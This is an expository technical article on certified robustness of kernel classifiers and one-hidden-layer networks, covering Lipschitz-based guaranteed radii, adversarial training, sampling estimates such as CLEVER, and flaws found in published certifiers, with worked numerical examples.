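# Certified robustness of kernel classifiers and one-hidden-layer networks under norm-bounded perturbations

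## What it means to guarantee a classifier's decision

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as an image or a computer file, to one of a fixed set of classes. It can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still fail on an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has deliberately given a small change, often too small for a person to notice. Researchers in certified robustness look for proofs that no change below a stated size alters the classifier's decision on a given input.

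Two papers developed such proofs for fairly simple models. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) derived a guaranteed distance for each input and computed it for kernel machines and neural networks with one hidden layer. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) also studied one-hidden-layer networks, but allowed small changes to every pixel of an image at once. In both papers, the training objective included a penalty on the classifier's sensitivity to input changes, so that training would favour classifiers with larger guarantees.

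### Scores, margins and perturbation balls

The input is a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, $d$ is 784, one number for the grey value of each pixel, usually scaled between 0 and 1. A classifier with $K$ classes computes scores $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, one for each class, and picks the class $c$ with the highest score. The margin of $c$ over another class $j$ is the difference $f_c(x) - f_j(x)$. A perturbation is a vector $\delta$ added to the input. It can change the decision only if the margin of $c$ over some other class is zero or negative at $x + \delta$.

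The size of a perturbation depends on the norm that measures it. Three norms matter here:

- The 1-norm, $\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|$, adds up the changes to all coordinates. A small budget in this norm still permits a large change to a few pixels.
- The 2-norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is ordinary Euclidean length.
- The infinity-norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single coordinate, with no limit on how many coordinates change.

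A perturbation ball of radius $\epsilon$ contains all inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ in the chosen norm. The same radius allows very different perturbations in different norms. An infinity-norm ball of radius 0.1 around an MNIST image lets every pixel move by a tenth of the range from black to white. The corners of that ball lie at a Euclidean distance of $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$ from the image, so a Euclidean guarantee would need a radius of 2.8 to cover it. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of these norms matches human perception exactly. Researchers use them because they are precise and because images that are very close in these norms usually look alike.

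One more definition connects the ball to the scores. Suppose a function is linear, $g(x) = \langle w, x \rangle$, where the brackets stand for the sum of the products $w_i x_i$. The dual norm of $w$ is the most that $g$ can increase when the input moves by a perturbation of size at most 1:

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} \langle w, \delta \rangle.$$

The 2-norm is its own dual, while the 1-norm and the infinity-norm are dual to each other. Cevher's lecture notes, *Mathematics of Data* (2023), derive the infinity-norm case in a few lines. Each coordinate may move by at most $\epsilon$, so the sum $\sum_i w_i \delta_i$ is largest when each moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The increase is then $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon \|w\|_1$.

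### A linear classifier, where the bound is exact

If the scores are linear, $f_j(x) = \langle w_j, x \rangle$, the margin over a rival is linear too, with weight vector $w = w_c - w_j$. A perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can lower this margin by at most $\epsilon \|w\|_*$, and some perturbation of that size lowers it by exactly this much. The margin therefore reaches zero at the distance

$$r = \frac{\langle w, x \rangle}{\|w\|_*}.$$

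For $w = (3, -4)$ and $x = (2, 0.5)$, the margin is $3 \times 2 - 4 \times 0.5 = 4$. Dividing it by the dual norm of $w$ gives the radius.

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of (3, −4) | Radius | Nearest point with margin zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-norm | $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$ | 4/5 = 0.8 | (1.52, 1.14) |
| infinity-norm | 3 + 4 = 7 | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 | (1.43, 1.07) |
| 1-norm | max(3, 4) = 4 | 4/4 = 1 | (2, 1.5) |

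The last column shows how the worst perturbation changes with the norm. Under the 2-norm, the input moves in the direction opposite to the weight vector. Under the infinity-norm, both coordinates move by the same amount, and under the 1-norm, only the coordinate with the largest weight changes. With more than two classes, the radius is the smallest of these quotients over all rival classes. If inputs must stay within a range, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, the radius remains valid. The true distance may be larger, however, because the nearest point with margin zero may lie outside the range.

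High dimension makes linear classifiers fragile under the infinity-norm. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observed that if $n$ weights have average magnitude $m$, a change of $\epsilon$ per coordinate can shift the score by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ even though $\epsilon$ stays fixed. They trained logistic regression to tell threes from sevens in MNIST. Its error was 1.6% on clean images and 99% after every pixel had moved by 0.25 in the worst direction. This direction is known exactly for a linear model, so 99% is the true worst-case error.

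### The two model classes

A kernel machine scores an input by its similarity to the $n$ training points $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$f_j(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{n} \alpha_{jr}\, k(x_r, x), \qquad k(x_r, x) = e^{-\gamma \|x_r - x\|_2^2}.$$

Training sets the coefficients $\alpha_{jr}$. The kernel $k$ is Gaussian here, so it equals 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The parameter $\gamma$ controls how fast it falls. With $\gamma = 1$, the kernel is about 0.37 at distance 1 and 0.02 at distance 2. The best-known kernel machine is the support vector machine.

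A one-hidden-layer network with $U$ hidden units has the scores

$$f_j(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{U} w_{jr}\, \sigma\big(\langle u_r, x \rangle\big).$$

Each hidden unit $r$ forms a weighted sum of the input with its weight vector $u_r$ and passes it through a nonlinear function $\sigma$, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\sigma(z) = \max(z, 0)$. The output weights $w_{jr}$ then combine the results into scores. Many papers, including that of Raghunathan and colleagues, call this a "two-layer" network because it has two layers of weights.

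The sensitivity of a kernel classifier or a one-hidden-layer network at a point is given by the gradient of the margin, the vector of the margin's rates of change in each coordinate. Unlike a fixed weight vector, this gradient varies from point to point. A guarantee therefore needs a bound on the gradient over the whole ball, and such a bound is usually not exact.

### Attacks and certificates

The distance from $x$ to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest perturbation that lets a rival draw level:

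$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{j \neq c} f_j(x + \delta) \ge f_c(x + \delta).$$

For nonlinear scores this problem is generally non-convex, so a search can get stuck at a suboptimal solution. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, notes that for ReLU networks even deciding whether a ball contains a change of decision is NP-complete. No known method solves all such problems in reasonable time, so in practice people compute a lower or upper bound on the distance.

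An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the decision. If it finds one, the size of that perturbation is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. A certificate is a computed proof that no perturbation in a given ball changes the decision, so the ball's radius is a lower bound on the distance. In the linear example, an attacker who changes only the first coordinate must lower it by 4/3, which gives an upper bound of about 1.33 on the Euclidean distance. Someone who could prove only that the dual norm is at most 7, when it is actually 5, would certify a radius of about 0.57. The true distance, 0.8, lies between the two bounds.

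When an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example in the ball, or the search may have missed one. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, dating from 2013) reports an early experiment in which a failed search was misleading. The experiment tested detectors that used keyword counts to identify malicious PDF files, and the attacker could only add keywords. A linear support vector machine almost always failed after five to ten additions. One-hidden-layer networks seemed much more robust, but this was because their scores were nearly flat around many malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped almost at once. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards legitimate files, it found ways past the networks too.

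A failed certificate is as inconclusive as a failed attack, because a loose certificate may fail to prove robustness that the model has, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. A successful attack shows that one perturbation changes the classifier's decision, whereas a successful certificate shows that no perturbation in the ball does, including those that future attacks might find. Some certificates hold only with high probability, such as those from randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input. The guarantees of Hein and Andriushchenko and of Raghunathan and colleagues are deterministic.

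A certificate proves that a classifier's decision is stable, but a stable decision can still be wrong. If a classifier mistakes a handwritten 3 for an 8 with a large margin, the certificate proves that it will also classify every image within the certified radius as an 8. Brau and colleagues point out that the model would need the true label at prediction time to certify correctness. They also distinguish robustness from certifiability. A linear classifier is always easy to certify, but its certified radii are small if its margins are small.

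### Clean, attacked and certified error

For this reason, evaluations on a test set combine stability with correctness. The clean error is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation. The attacked error at radius $\epsilon$ is the share that it gets wrong either without a perturbation or after a particular attack within that radius. The certified error is the share that it gets wrong without a perturbation or that have no certificate at radius $\epsilon$. Many papers report accuracies instead, which are the complements of these errors. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists standard, certified and attacked accuracy side by side. Attacked accuracy can never be lower than certified accuracy.

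Suppose a classifier mislabels 5 of 100 test images. An attack changes the decision on 15 of the other 95, and a certificate covers another 60. The clean error is 5%, the attacked error 20% and the certified error 40%. The error under the best possible attack lies between 20% and 40%, because the remaining 20 images were neither successfully attacked nor certified. Raghunathan and colleagues reported a clean error of 4.2% on MNIST and a certified error of 35% for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. No attack within that limit can push the error on those test images above 35%, though even the best attack may not reach it.

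### Why adversarial training gives no guarantee

The most common defence, adversarial training, trains the classifier on perturbed inputs that an attack finds along the way. Its goal is a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the classifier's parameters, $y$ is the correct class, and $L$ is the loss, which is large when the classifier does badly. The inner maximum is the worst loss in the perturbation ball, and the outer minimum is taken over $\theta$ to keep this worst loss low on average. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, took this formulation from robust optimisation, the study of decisions that must work even in the worst case when data are uncertain. They considered the exact inner maximum intractable in general and replaced it with a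 single step up the gradient.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used a stronger search, projected gradient descent (PGD), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. PGD takes many small steps that increase the loss, and whenever a step leaves the ball, it moves the input back to the nearest point inside. They note that a small enough value of the true min-max objective would be a guarantee. For a two-class linear model, one can compute that value because the worst perturbation lowers the margin by $\epsilon \|w\|_*$.

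For a neural network, PGD finds some perturbation $\hat\delta$, and the loss at $x + \hat\delta$ is at most the worst loss in the ball. Training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst loss. This bound can fall because the network has become more robust, or because the search has become worse at finding perturbations that still produce a high loss. Raghunathan and colleagues add that the objective is too low where the search fails, so training may favour parameters that make the search fail.

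To test how reliable the search was, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball for individual images. The final losses clustered closely, without outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient searches would not do much better, but the researchers concede that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also distinguishes resistance to attacks from a guarantee, describing adversarially trained networks as typically strong against the kinds of attack used in training but not amenable to formal guarantees. Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst loss, and when that bound is low enough, no perturbation in the ball can change the decision.

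### From broken defences to proofs

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces adversarial examples against linear spam filters to 2004. In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to find them in a wider range of models. Biggio and colleagues evaded support vector machines with linear and Gaussian kernels, as well as networks with one hidden layer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, studied deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". One small digit classifier had a test error of 1.54%, but they reduced its accuracy to zero with a typical change of about 0.065 per pixel. Random noise more than ten times as large made the digits hard to read, but about half were still classified correctly.

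Szegedy and colleagues also took an early step toward a guarantee. They bounded the Lipschitz constant of each layer, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, and multiplied the bounds to limit the sensitivity of the whole network. A small product rules out adversarial examples, but the bounds they listed for eight layers of a well-known image classifier multiply to almost 800,000, which is much too large to establish whether such examples exist.

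Most early defences had no proof of robustness, and many were later broken. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then designed attacks that succeeded against it every time. In this context, Hein and Andriushchenko, and soon afterwards Raghunathan and colleagues, argued for guarantees that hold against any attack within a stated radius in a given norm.

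More unproved defences failed in the following months. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences without certificates from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018. Seven relied on hiding useful gradients from the attacker, for example through operations with no derivative or added randomness. New attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. PGD-based adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on hidden gradients, and its claims held up. Athalye and colleagues left out two defences with provable claims, including the certificate of Raghunathan and colleagues.

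## From margin and gradient to a guaranteed radius

For a linear classifier, the guaranteed radius is the margin divided by the dual norm of its gradient. Hein and Andriushchenko extended this to nonlinear scores by dividing the margin by its steepest rate of change within a ball around the input. Their Theorem 2.1 covers any classifier whose scores have continuous gradients.

### The theorem and its proof

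Let $c$ be the class that the classifier picks at $x$, and write $g_j(y) = f_c(y) - f_j(y)$ for its margin over a rival $j$. The $p$-norm measures perturbations and the $q$-norm is its dual, so that $1/p + 1/q = 1$. For a ball of radius $R$ around $x$, define

$$L_j(R) = \max_{\|y - x\|_p \le R} \|\nabla g_j(y)\|_q.$$

This is the local cross-Lipschitz constant, where "cross" refers to the difference between two scores. The theorem states that the decision stays the same for every perturbation with

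$$\|\delta\|_p \le \alpha = \max_{R > 0} \, \min\Big\{ \min_{j \neq c} \frac{g_j(x)}{L_j(R)}, \; R \Big\}.$$

The proof follows the margin along the straight line from $x$ to $x + \delta$. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the total change is the integral of the rate of change along the line:

$$g_j(x + \delta) = g_j(x) + \int_0^1 \langle \nabla g_j(x + t\delta), \delta \rangle \, dt.$$

Hölder's inequality, $|\langle a, b \rangle| \le \|a\|_q \|b\|_p$, limits how negative the integral can be:

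$$g_j(x + \delta) \ge g_j(x) - \|\delta\|_p \int_0^1 \|\nabla g_j(x + t\delta)\|_q \, dt.$$

The remaining integral is the average gradient norm along one particular line. An attacker may choose any line, so the proof replaces this average with the maximum over the ball. If $\|\delta\|_p \le R$, the whole line lies inside the ball and the average is at most $L_j(R)$. A longer perturbation may leave the ball and meet steeper gradients outside it, so the resulting bound holds only up to $R$:

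$$g_j(x + \delta) \ge g_j(x) - L_j(R)\, \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{whenever } \|\delta\|_p \le R.$$

The right-hand side is non-negative when $\|\delta\|_p \le g_j(x) / L_j(R)$, so a perturbation no larger than both this quotient and $R$ cannot put rival $j$ ahead. Taking the smallest quotient over all rivals extends the guarantee to every other class. The argument works for any $R$, so we can choose the $R$ that gives the largest radius. A tie is still possible at exactly that radius, as it is for a linear classifier, but every margin is positive strictly inside it.

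A larger $R$ raises the cap but can lower the quotient by bringing steeper regions into the ball. Every choice of $R$ gives a valid certificate, so a crude search over $R$ only makes the certificate less tight. The certificate also stays valid if an upper bound replaces the exact value of $L_j(R)$, and practical certificates rely on such bounds because the exact maximum is usually too hard to compute. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the maximum only needs to be taken over the part of the ball inside that range.

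Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, reached the same bound with a geometric argument. Near $x$, the graph of the margin must stay inside a double cone whose sides have slopes $\pm L$, so the margin cannot reach zero before the lower side of the cone does. They also used one-sided directional derivatives to extend the result to ReLU networks, which have no gradient at the points where a unit switches on or off. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states, for the 2-norm, that the largest gradient norm on a convex set equals the smallest valid Lipschitz constant, so using gradients to measure sensitivity on a ball does not loosen the bound.

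### The same inequality with a fixed ball

Raghunathan and colleagues start from the same integral and the same use of Hölder's inequality, but they fix the ball in advance. Each pixel may change by at most $\epsilon$, so the perturbation norm is the infinity-norm and the gradient norm is the 1-norm:

$$g_j(x + \delta) \ge g_j(x) - \epsilon \max_{\|y - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\nabla g_j(y)\|_1.$$

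If the right-hand side is positive for every rival class, the decision is safe throughout the ball. This applies the theorem with $R = \epsilon$ to check whether a given radius is safe, rather than to find the largest safe radius. The maximum is still intractable in general, so Raghunathan and colleagues bound it with a semidefinite programme.

The expression $g_j(x) - \epsilon \|\nabla g_j(x)\|_1$ is the worst case of a linear approximation to the margin, which is accurate only very close to $x$. The only gradient it needs is the one at $x$, which a single pass through the network computes. The fast gradient sign method, an attack that moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in one step, relies on the same approximation. Raghunathan and colleagues point out that defences trained to shrink the gradient at the training points tend to produce scores that curve sharply nearby. This is a form of gradient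 masking, which means hiding useful gradients from an attacker.

The gradient at $x$ can support a proof if something also limits how fast the gradient changes. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, derived such a guarantee for twice-differentiable scores. In the 2-norm, let $b$ be the gradient norm of the margin at $x$, and let $a$ be the largest spectral norm of its matrix of second derivatives over the ball. The margin at $x + \delta$ is then at least $g_j(x) - b\|\delta\| - \tfrac{1}{2} a \|\delta\|^2$. Solving for the point where this reaches zero gives the radius

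$$\frac{-b + \sqrt{b^2 + 2a\, g_j(x)}}{a},$$

again capped at $R$. This still requires a maximum over the whole ball, though now of the curvature.

### Local and global constants

A one-dimensional example shows how much the choice of constant matters. Let the margin be $g(x) = \tanh(4x)$, which rises steeply around zero and levels off near $-1$ on the left and $1$ on the right. At $x = 1$ the margin is 0.9993, and the true distance to the boundary is 1.

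The slope of $g$ is steepest at zero, where it equals 4. This is the global Lipschitz constant, and it certifies a radius of $0.9993 / 4 \approx 0.25$. The slope at $x = 1$ itself is only 0.0054. Dividing the margin by that slope would suggest a distance of about 186, which is wildly wrong because the function is so flat at this point. The theorem uses the steepest slope within distance $R$ of the input:

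| $R$ | Steepest slope within $R$ of $x = 1$ | Margin divided by slope | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.28 | 3.54 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 1.22 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 0.72 | 1.39 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 2.24 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The cap limits the certificate when $R$ is small, and the steep transition limits it when $R$ is large. The certified radius is largest, at about 0.72, where the two limits meet. It falls 0.28 short of the true radius entirely because the bound uses the maximum slope instead of the average. The average slope between 1 and 0 is about 1, but the slope at the end of the path is 4. The second-order formula gives a radius of about 0.62.

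Hein and Andriushchenko argue that an ideal robust classifier looks much like this function, roughly constant over large regions with sharp transitions between classes. The transitions alone determine the global Lipschitz constant, which applies even to inputs far from them. Changing the margin to $\tanh(40x)$ leaves the decisions and the true distance of 1 unchanged, but shrinks the global certificate to 0.025 and increases the local one to about 0.94.

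However, a global constant can give a tight certificate. The margin $g(x) = x$ gives the same decisions as $\tanh(4x)$, and its global constant of 1 certifies the full distance to the boundary at $x = 1$. Brau and colleagues describe signed-distance classifiers, which are built so that the score equals the distance to the boundary, with a sign for the side, so their global certificates are exact. The looseness in the tanh example therefore comes from the shape of the scores. Bounding the slope locally or training scores that rise more evenly can address it.

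### Score differences and score vectors

The theorem bounds the gradient of a score difference because only differences affect the decision. If a perturbation raises two scores by the same amount, their order does not change. One could instead bound each score separately and add the results, since

$$\|\nabla f_c(y) - \nabla f_j(y)\|_q \le \|\nabla f_c(y)\|_q + \|\nabla f_j(y)\|_q,$$

but this ignores any cancellation. Take two linear scores with weight vectors $(13, 6)$ and $(10, 10)$. Their difference is $(3, -4)$, the weight vector of the earlier worked example, which had a margin of 4 and an exact Euclidean radius of 0.8. The separate norms add up to about 28.5, which would certify only 0.14.

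A simpler certificate treats all the scores as one vector. Suppose the map from inputs to score vectors has a known global Lipschitz constant $L$ in the 2-norm. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that the decision cannot change within the radius

$$\frac{f_c(x) - \max_{j \neq c} f_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\, L}.$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ arises because the margin depends on two scores. If these scores change by $a_1$ and $a_2$, then $\sqrt{a_1^2 + a_2^2} \le L\|\delta\|_2$. The margin falls by at most $|a_1| + |a_2|$, which is largest, at $\sqrt{2}\,L\|\delta\|_2$, when the higher score falls and the other rises by the same amount. Brau and colleagues give the general form, in which the factor is the $q$-th root of 2. It equals 2 when changes to both inputs and scores are measured in the infinity-norm.

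In the linear example, $L$ is about 19.8 and the certificate is again only 0.14. The two scores mostly rise and fall together, but the certificate has to hold for the worst combination of changes that $L$ allows. Using $L$ doesn't reduce the certificate when the scores move in exactly opposite directions. For example, if the tanh margin comes from the scores $\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(4x)$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(4x)$, then $L = 2\sqrt{2}$ and the certificate is 0.25, the same as before.

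The score-vector certificate is attractive because, once $L$ is known, certifying an input takes only one evaluation of the network and one division, whereas a local constant has to be bounded again for every input. Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version that recovers some of the cancellation, which they used in their experiments. It multiplies a Lipschitz constant for everything before the last layer by the norm of the difference between two rows of output weights.

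Finding a good value of $L$ is difficult for deep networks. The usual bound is still the product of layer constants that Szegedy and colleagues used. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared this product with global and local constants estimated from the largest gradients that a search found. In an ordinarily trained convolutional network, the product was about 40 times the estimated global constant, which was only 1.13 times the local one. After training that enlarged margins relative to the bound, the product was only 1.42 times the global constant. These estimates suggest that, in the ordinarily trained network, a better way of combining the layers would have helped much more than a local constant.

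### How guarantees fail in practice

All these certificates divide by a Lipschitz constant or an upper bound on it. If the value used is too small, the radius is too large and the guarantee is false, even if the theorem is correct.

#### Estimates from samples

The CLEVER score replaces the exact local constant with a statistical estimate. Weng and colleagues draw batches of random points in a ball around the input, compute the gradient norm of the margin at each point, and record the largest value in each batch. Their main experiments used 500 batches of 1,024 points. Based on extreme value theory, which describes the distribution of maxima, they fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the recorded values and use its finite upper endpoint as the estimate of $L_j(R)$.

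The method runs on large image classifiers for which no useful bound was available at the time, but its output is not a certificate. When Weng and colleagues tested it on Inception-v3, the score exceeded the Euclidean size of a successful attack for up to 25% of images, so it was not a lower bound on the distance to the boundary for those images. For the other two large networks they tested, this happened for at most 4% of images.

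Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER estimates a bound rather than proving one. His counterexample rounds each input value to one of 255 levels per unit before passing it to an undefended network. The network works almost as before, but its gradient is zero at almost every point, so random sampling finds only zero gradients and the score indicates very high robustness. Because the rounding function has jumps, it has no finite Lipschitz constant and falls outside the theory. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with steep ramps. If the ramps are narrow enough, any fixed number of samples will almost certainly miss them. He added that the score does not show when this has happened.

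In their reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng and colleagues say that the score is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input and can therefore compute gradients as if the rounding step were absent. They tested this on a 121-layer image classifier with two transformations that hide gradients. For the runner-up class, the average score was 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with coarser colour values and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so the hidden gradients did not inflate it. This answers the concern about known masking steps, but the score is still an estimate and not a bound, because a finite sample can still miss a steep region.

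#### Power iteration

Even a certificate based on layer constants can contain a hidden estimate. In the 2-norm, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weight matrix $M$ can stretch a vector. Power iteration, the standard way to compute it, starts from a random vector $v$, multiplies it repeatedly by $M^\top M$, and returns the stretch $\|Mv\|_2 / \|v\|_2$. The result approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early underestimates the norm and makes the certified radius too large.

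Gram iteration approaches from above. It replaces the matrix itself with $M^\top M$ at each step, takes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), which is never smaller than the spectral norm, and then undoes the squaring with repeated square roots. For a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 2, whose spectral norm is 3, the two methods give:

| Steps | Power iteration from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
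|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 3.61 |
| 1 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| 2 | 2.97 | 3.01 |

Tsuzuku and colleagues keep power iteration but add a correction for the remaining error. Their theorem guarantees only about a 20% chance that the correction is large enough when the iteration starts from one random vector. Running it from 128 random vectors and taking the largest resulting bound reduces the chance of failure to less than one in a trillion.

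#### Errors in a published certifier

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the code of a certifier that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson published in 2021. They found three ways to make it issue false certificates, apart from its reliance on power iteration.

The most damaging flaw was a bug in the power iteration. To avoid division by zero, the code added $10^{-9}$ to the length of each vector before rescaling it. For layers with very small weights, this addition outweighed the true length, so the computed constant was too low. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary digit classifier with 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last. These changes cancel out, so the network was no more robust than before. The certifier nevertheless reported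 that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

Another bug was that the code certified an input at every radius if all its scores were equal, although such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary. The third bug occurred with weights near $10^{-38}$, close to the smallest number that the format represents at full precision. Rounding made the computed Lipschitz constant zero, which made the certified radius unlimited.

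Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier that uses Gram iteration and exact fractions, and proved its code correct with a program verifier. On a digit classifier trained for robustness, it certified 95.74% of test images at radius 0.3, only slightly fewer than the 95.76% certified by the earlier code. Ensuring soundness did add computing time. Bounding the constants took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for one trained on the colour images of CIFAR-10.

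#### Rounding in the network itself

The verified certifier still assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers. Deployed networks round every operation, and rounding can make the scores of two inputs differ by a fixed amount, however close the inputs are. A deployed network therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, a point Goodfellow had already made about CLEVER.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found false certificates for all three networks on which Tobler and colleagues had evaluated their certifier, but only at radii between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. At the usual radii, his search found no counterexample for any certified test image.

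The results were different when an adversary could choose the weights. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two nearly cancel, and biases do not enter the Lipschitz constant, so the change had almost no effect on the certifier's calculations. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large intermediate values made rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy was still 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, but Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. On the CIFAR-10 network, the same manipulation produced false certificates for at least 370 images, or 7.9% of those certified.

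Murray computes a separate bound on the rounding error over the whole ball and requires the margin to exceed the Lipschitz term plus this bound. A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix the problem, because the rounding error does not shrink as two inputs get closer. His check rejected every certificate he had refuted. It still took only milliseconds per input, and only the CIFAR-10 network lost a notable share of its certified accuracy.

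## Computing a certified radius for a kernel classifier

Certifying a radius with Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem requires an upper bound on $L_j(R)$, the steepest gradient of the margin within distance $R$ of the input. They derived such a bound for Gaussian-kernel machines, but only for Euclidean perturbations. The bound adapts to the classifier's shape near each input, but computing it takes billions of operations per image when the training set is large. A certificate based on the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm takes much less computation. This norm measures the size of a score function in the function space that the kernel defines.

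### Bounding the gradient pair by pair

Let $c$ be the predicted class and $j$ a rival, and let $\beta_r = \alpha_{cr} - \alpha_{jr}$ be the difference between their coefficients for training point $x_r$. The margin is then $g(y) = \sum_r \beta_r k(x_r, y)$, and its gradient is a weighted sum of the vectors $y - x_r$. The squared length of that sum has one term for every pair of training points:

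$$\|\nabla g(y)\|_2^2 = 4\gamma^2 \sum_{r,s=1}^{n} \beta_r \beta_s\, A_{rs}(y)\, E_{rs}(y),$$

$$A_{rs}(y) = \langle y - x_r,\, y - x_s \rangle, \qquad E_{rs}(y) = e^{-\gamma \left(\|y - x_r\|_2^2 + \|y - x_s\|_2^2\right)}.$$

Maximising the whole sum over a ball is a non-convex problem. Lemma 2.1 of Hein and Andriushchenko avoids it by giving the largest and smallest value of each $A_{rs}$ and each $E_{rs}$ separately. The lemma has a simple geometric reading. Let $m$ be the midpoint between $x_r$ and $x_s$, let $D$ be the distance between them, and let $\rho = \|y - m\|_2$. Then

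$$A_{rs} = \rho^2 - \tfrac{1}{4} D^2, \qquad E_{rs} = e^{-\gamma \left(2\rho^2 + \frac{1}{2} D^2\right)},$$

so both factors depend on $y$ only through its distance to the midpoint. If the input $x$ lies at distance $h$ from $m$, then $\rho$ ranges from $\max(h - R, 0)$ to $h + R$ over the ball. The far end gives the maximum of $A_{rs}$ and the minimum of $E_{rs}$, and the near end gives the reverse.

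Proposition 2.1 combines these four values according to the signs. If $\beta_r\beta_s$ is positive, the proof needs an upper bound on the product $A_{rs}E_{rs}$. This is $A^{\max}E^{\max}$ when $A^{\max}$ is positive. When $A^{\max}$ is negative, it is $A^{\max}E^{\min}$, because the smallest Gaussian factor brings a negative number closest to zero. If $\beta_r\beta_s$ is negative, the proof needs a lower bound instead, which is $A^{\min}E^{\min}$ for positive $A^{\min}$ and $A^{\min}E^{\max}$ for negative $A^{\min}$. Writing $T_{rs}(R)$ for whichever bound applies, the result is

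$$L_j(R) \le 2\gamma \sqrt{\sum_{r,s=1}^{n} \beta_r \beta_s\, T_{rs}(R)}.$$

The square root covers the whole double sum, because the sum bounds the squared norm of the gradient.

### A classifier with two training points

Take a one-dimensional classifier with training points $1$ and $-1$, $\gamma = 1$, and the margin

$$g(y) = k(y, 1) - k(y, -1) = e^{-(y-1)^2} - e^{-(y+1)^2}.$$

The decision boundary is at zero, so the input $x = 1$ is at a true distance of 1 from it. The margin at $x = 1$ is $1 - e^{-4} \approx 0.982$. For $R = 0.6$, the gradient is largest at $y = 0.4$, the point of the ball nearest the boundary. The table compares the terms of the double sum at that point with the bounds from Proposition 2.1.

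| Pair of training points | Exact term at y = 0.4 | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with itself | 0.175 | 0.360 |
| −1 with itself | 0.039 | 0.134 |
| 1 with −1, in both orders | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| Sum | 0.379 | 0.659 |
| Gradient norm (2 × square root of the sum) | 1.23 | 1.62 |

Dividing the margin by 1.62 gives a radius of 0.60, about the largest that any choice of $R$ yields. Replacing the bound with the exact steepest gradient increases the certified radius to 0.72.

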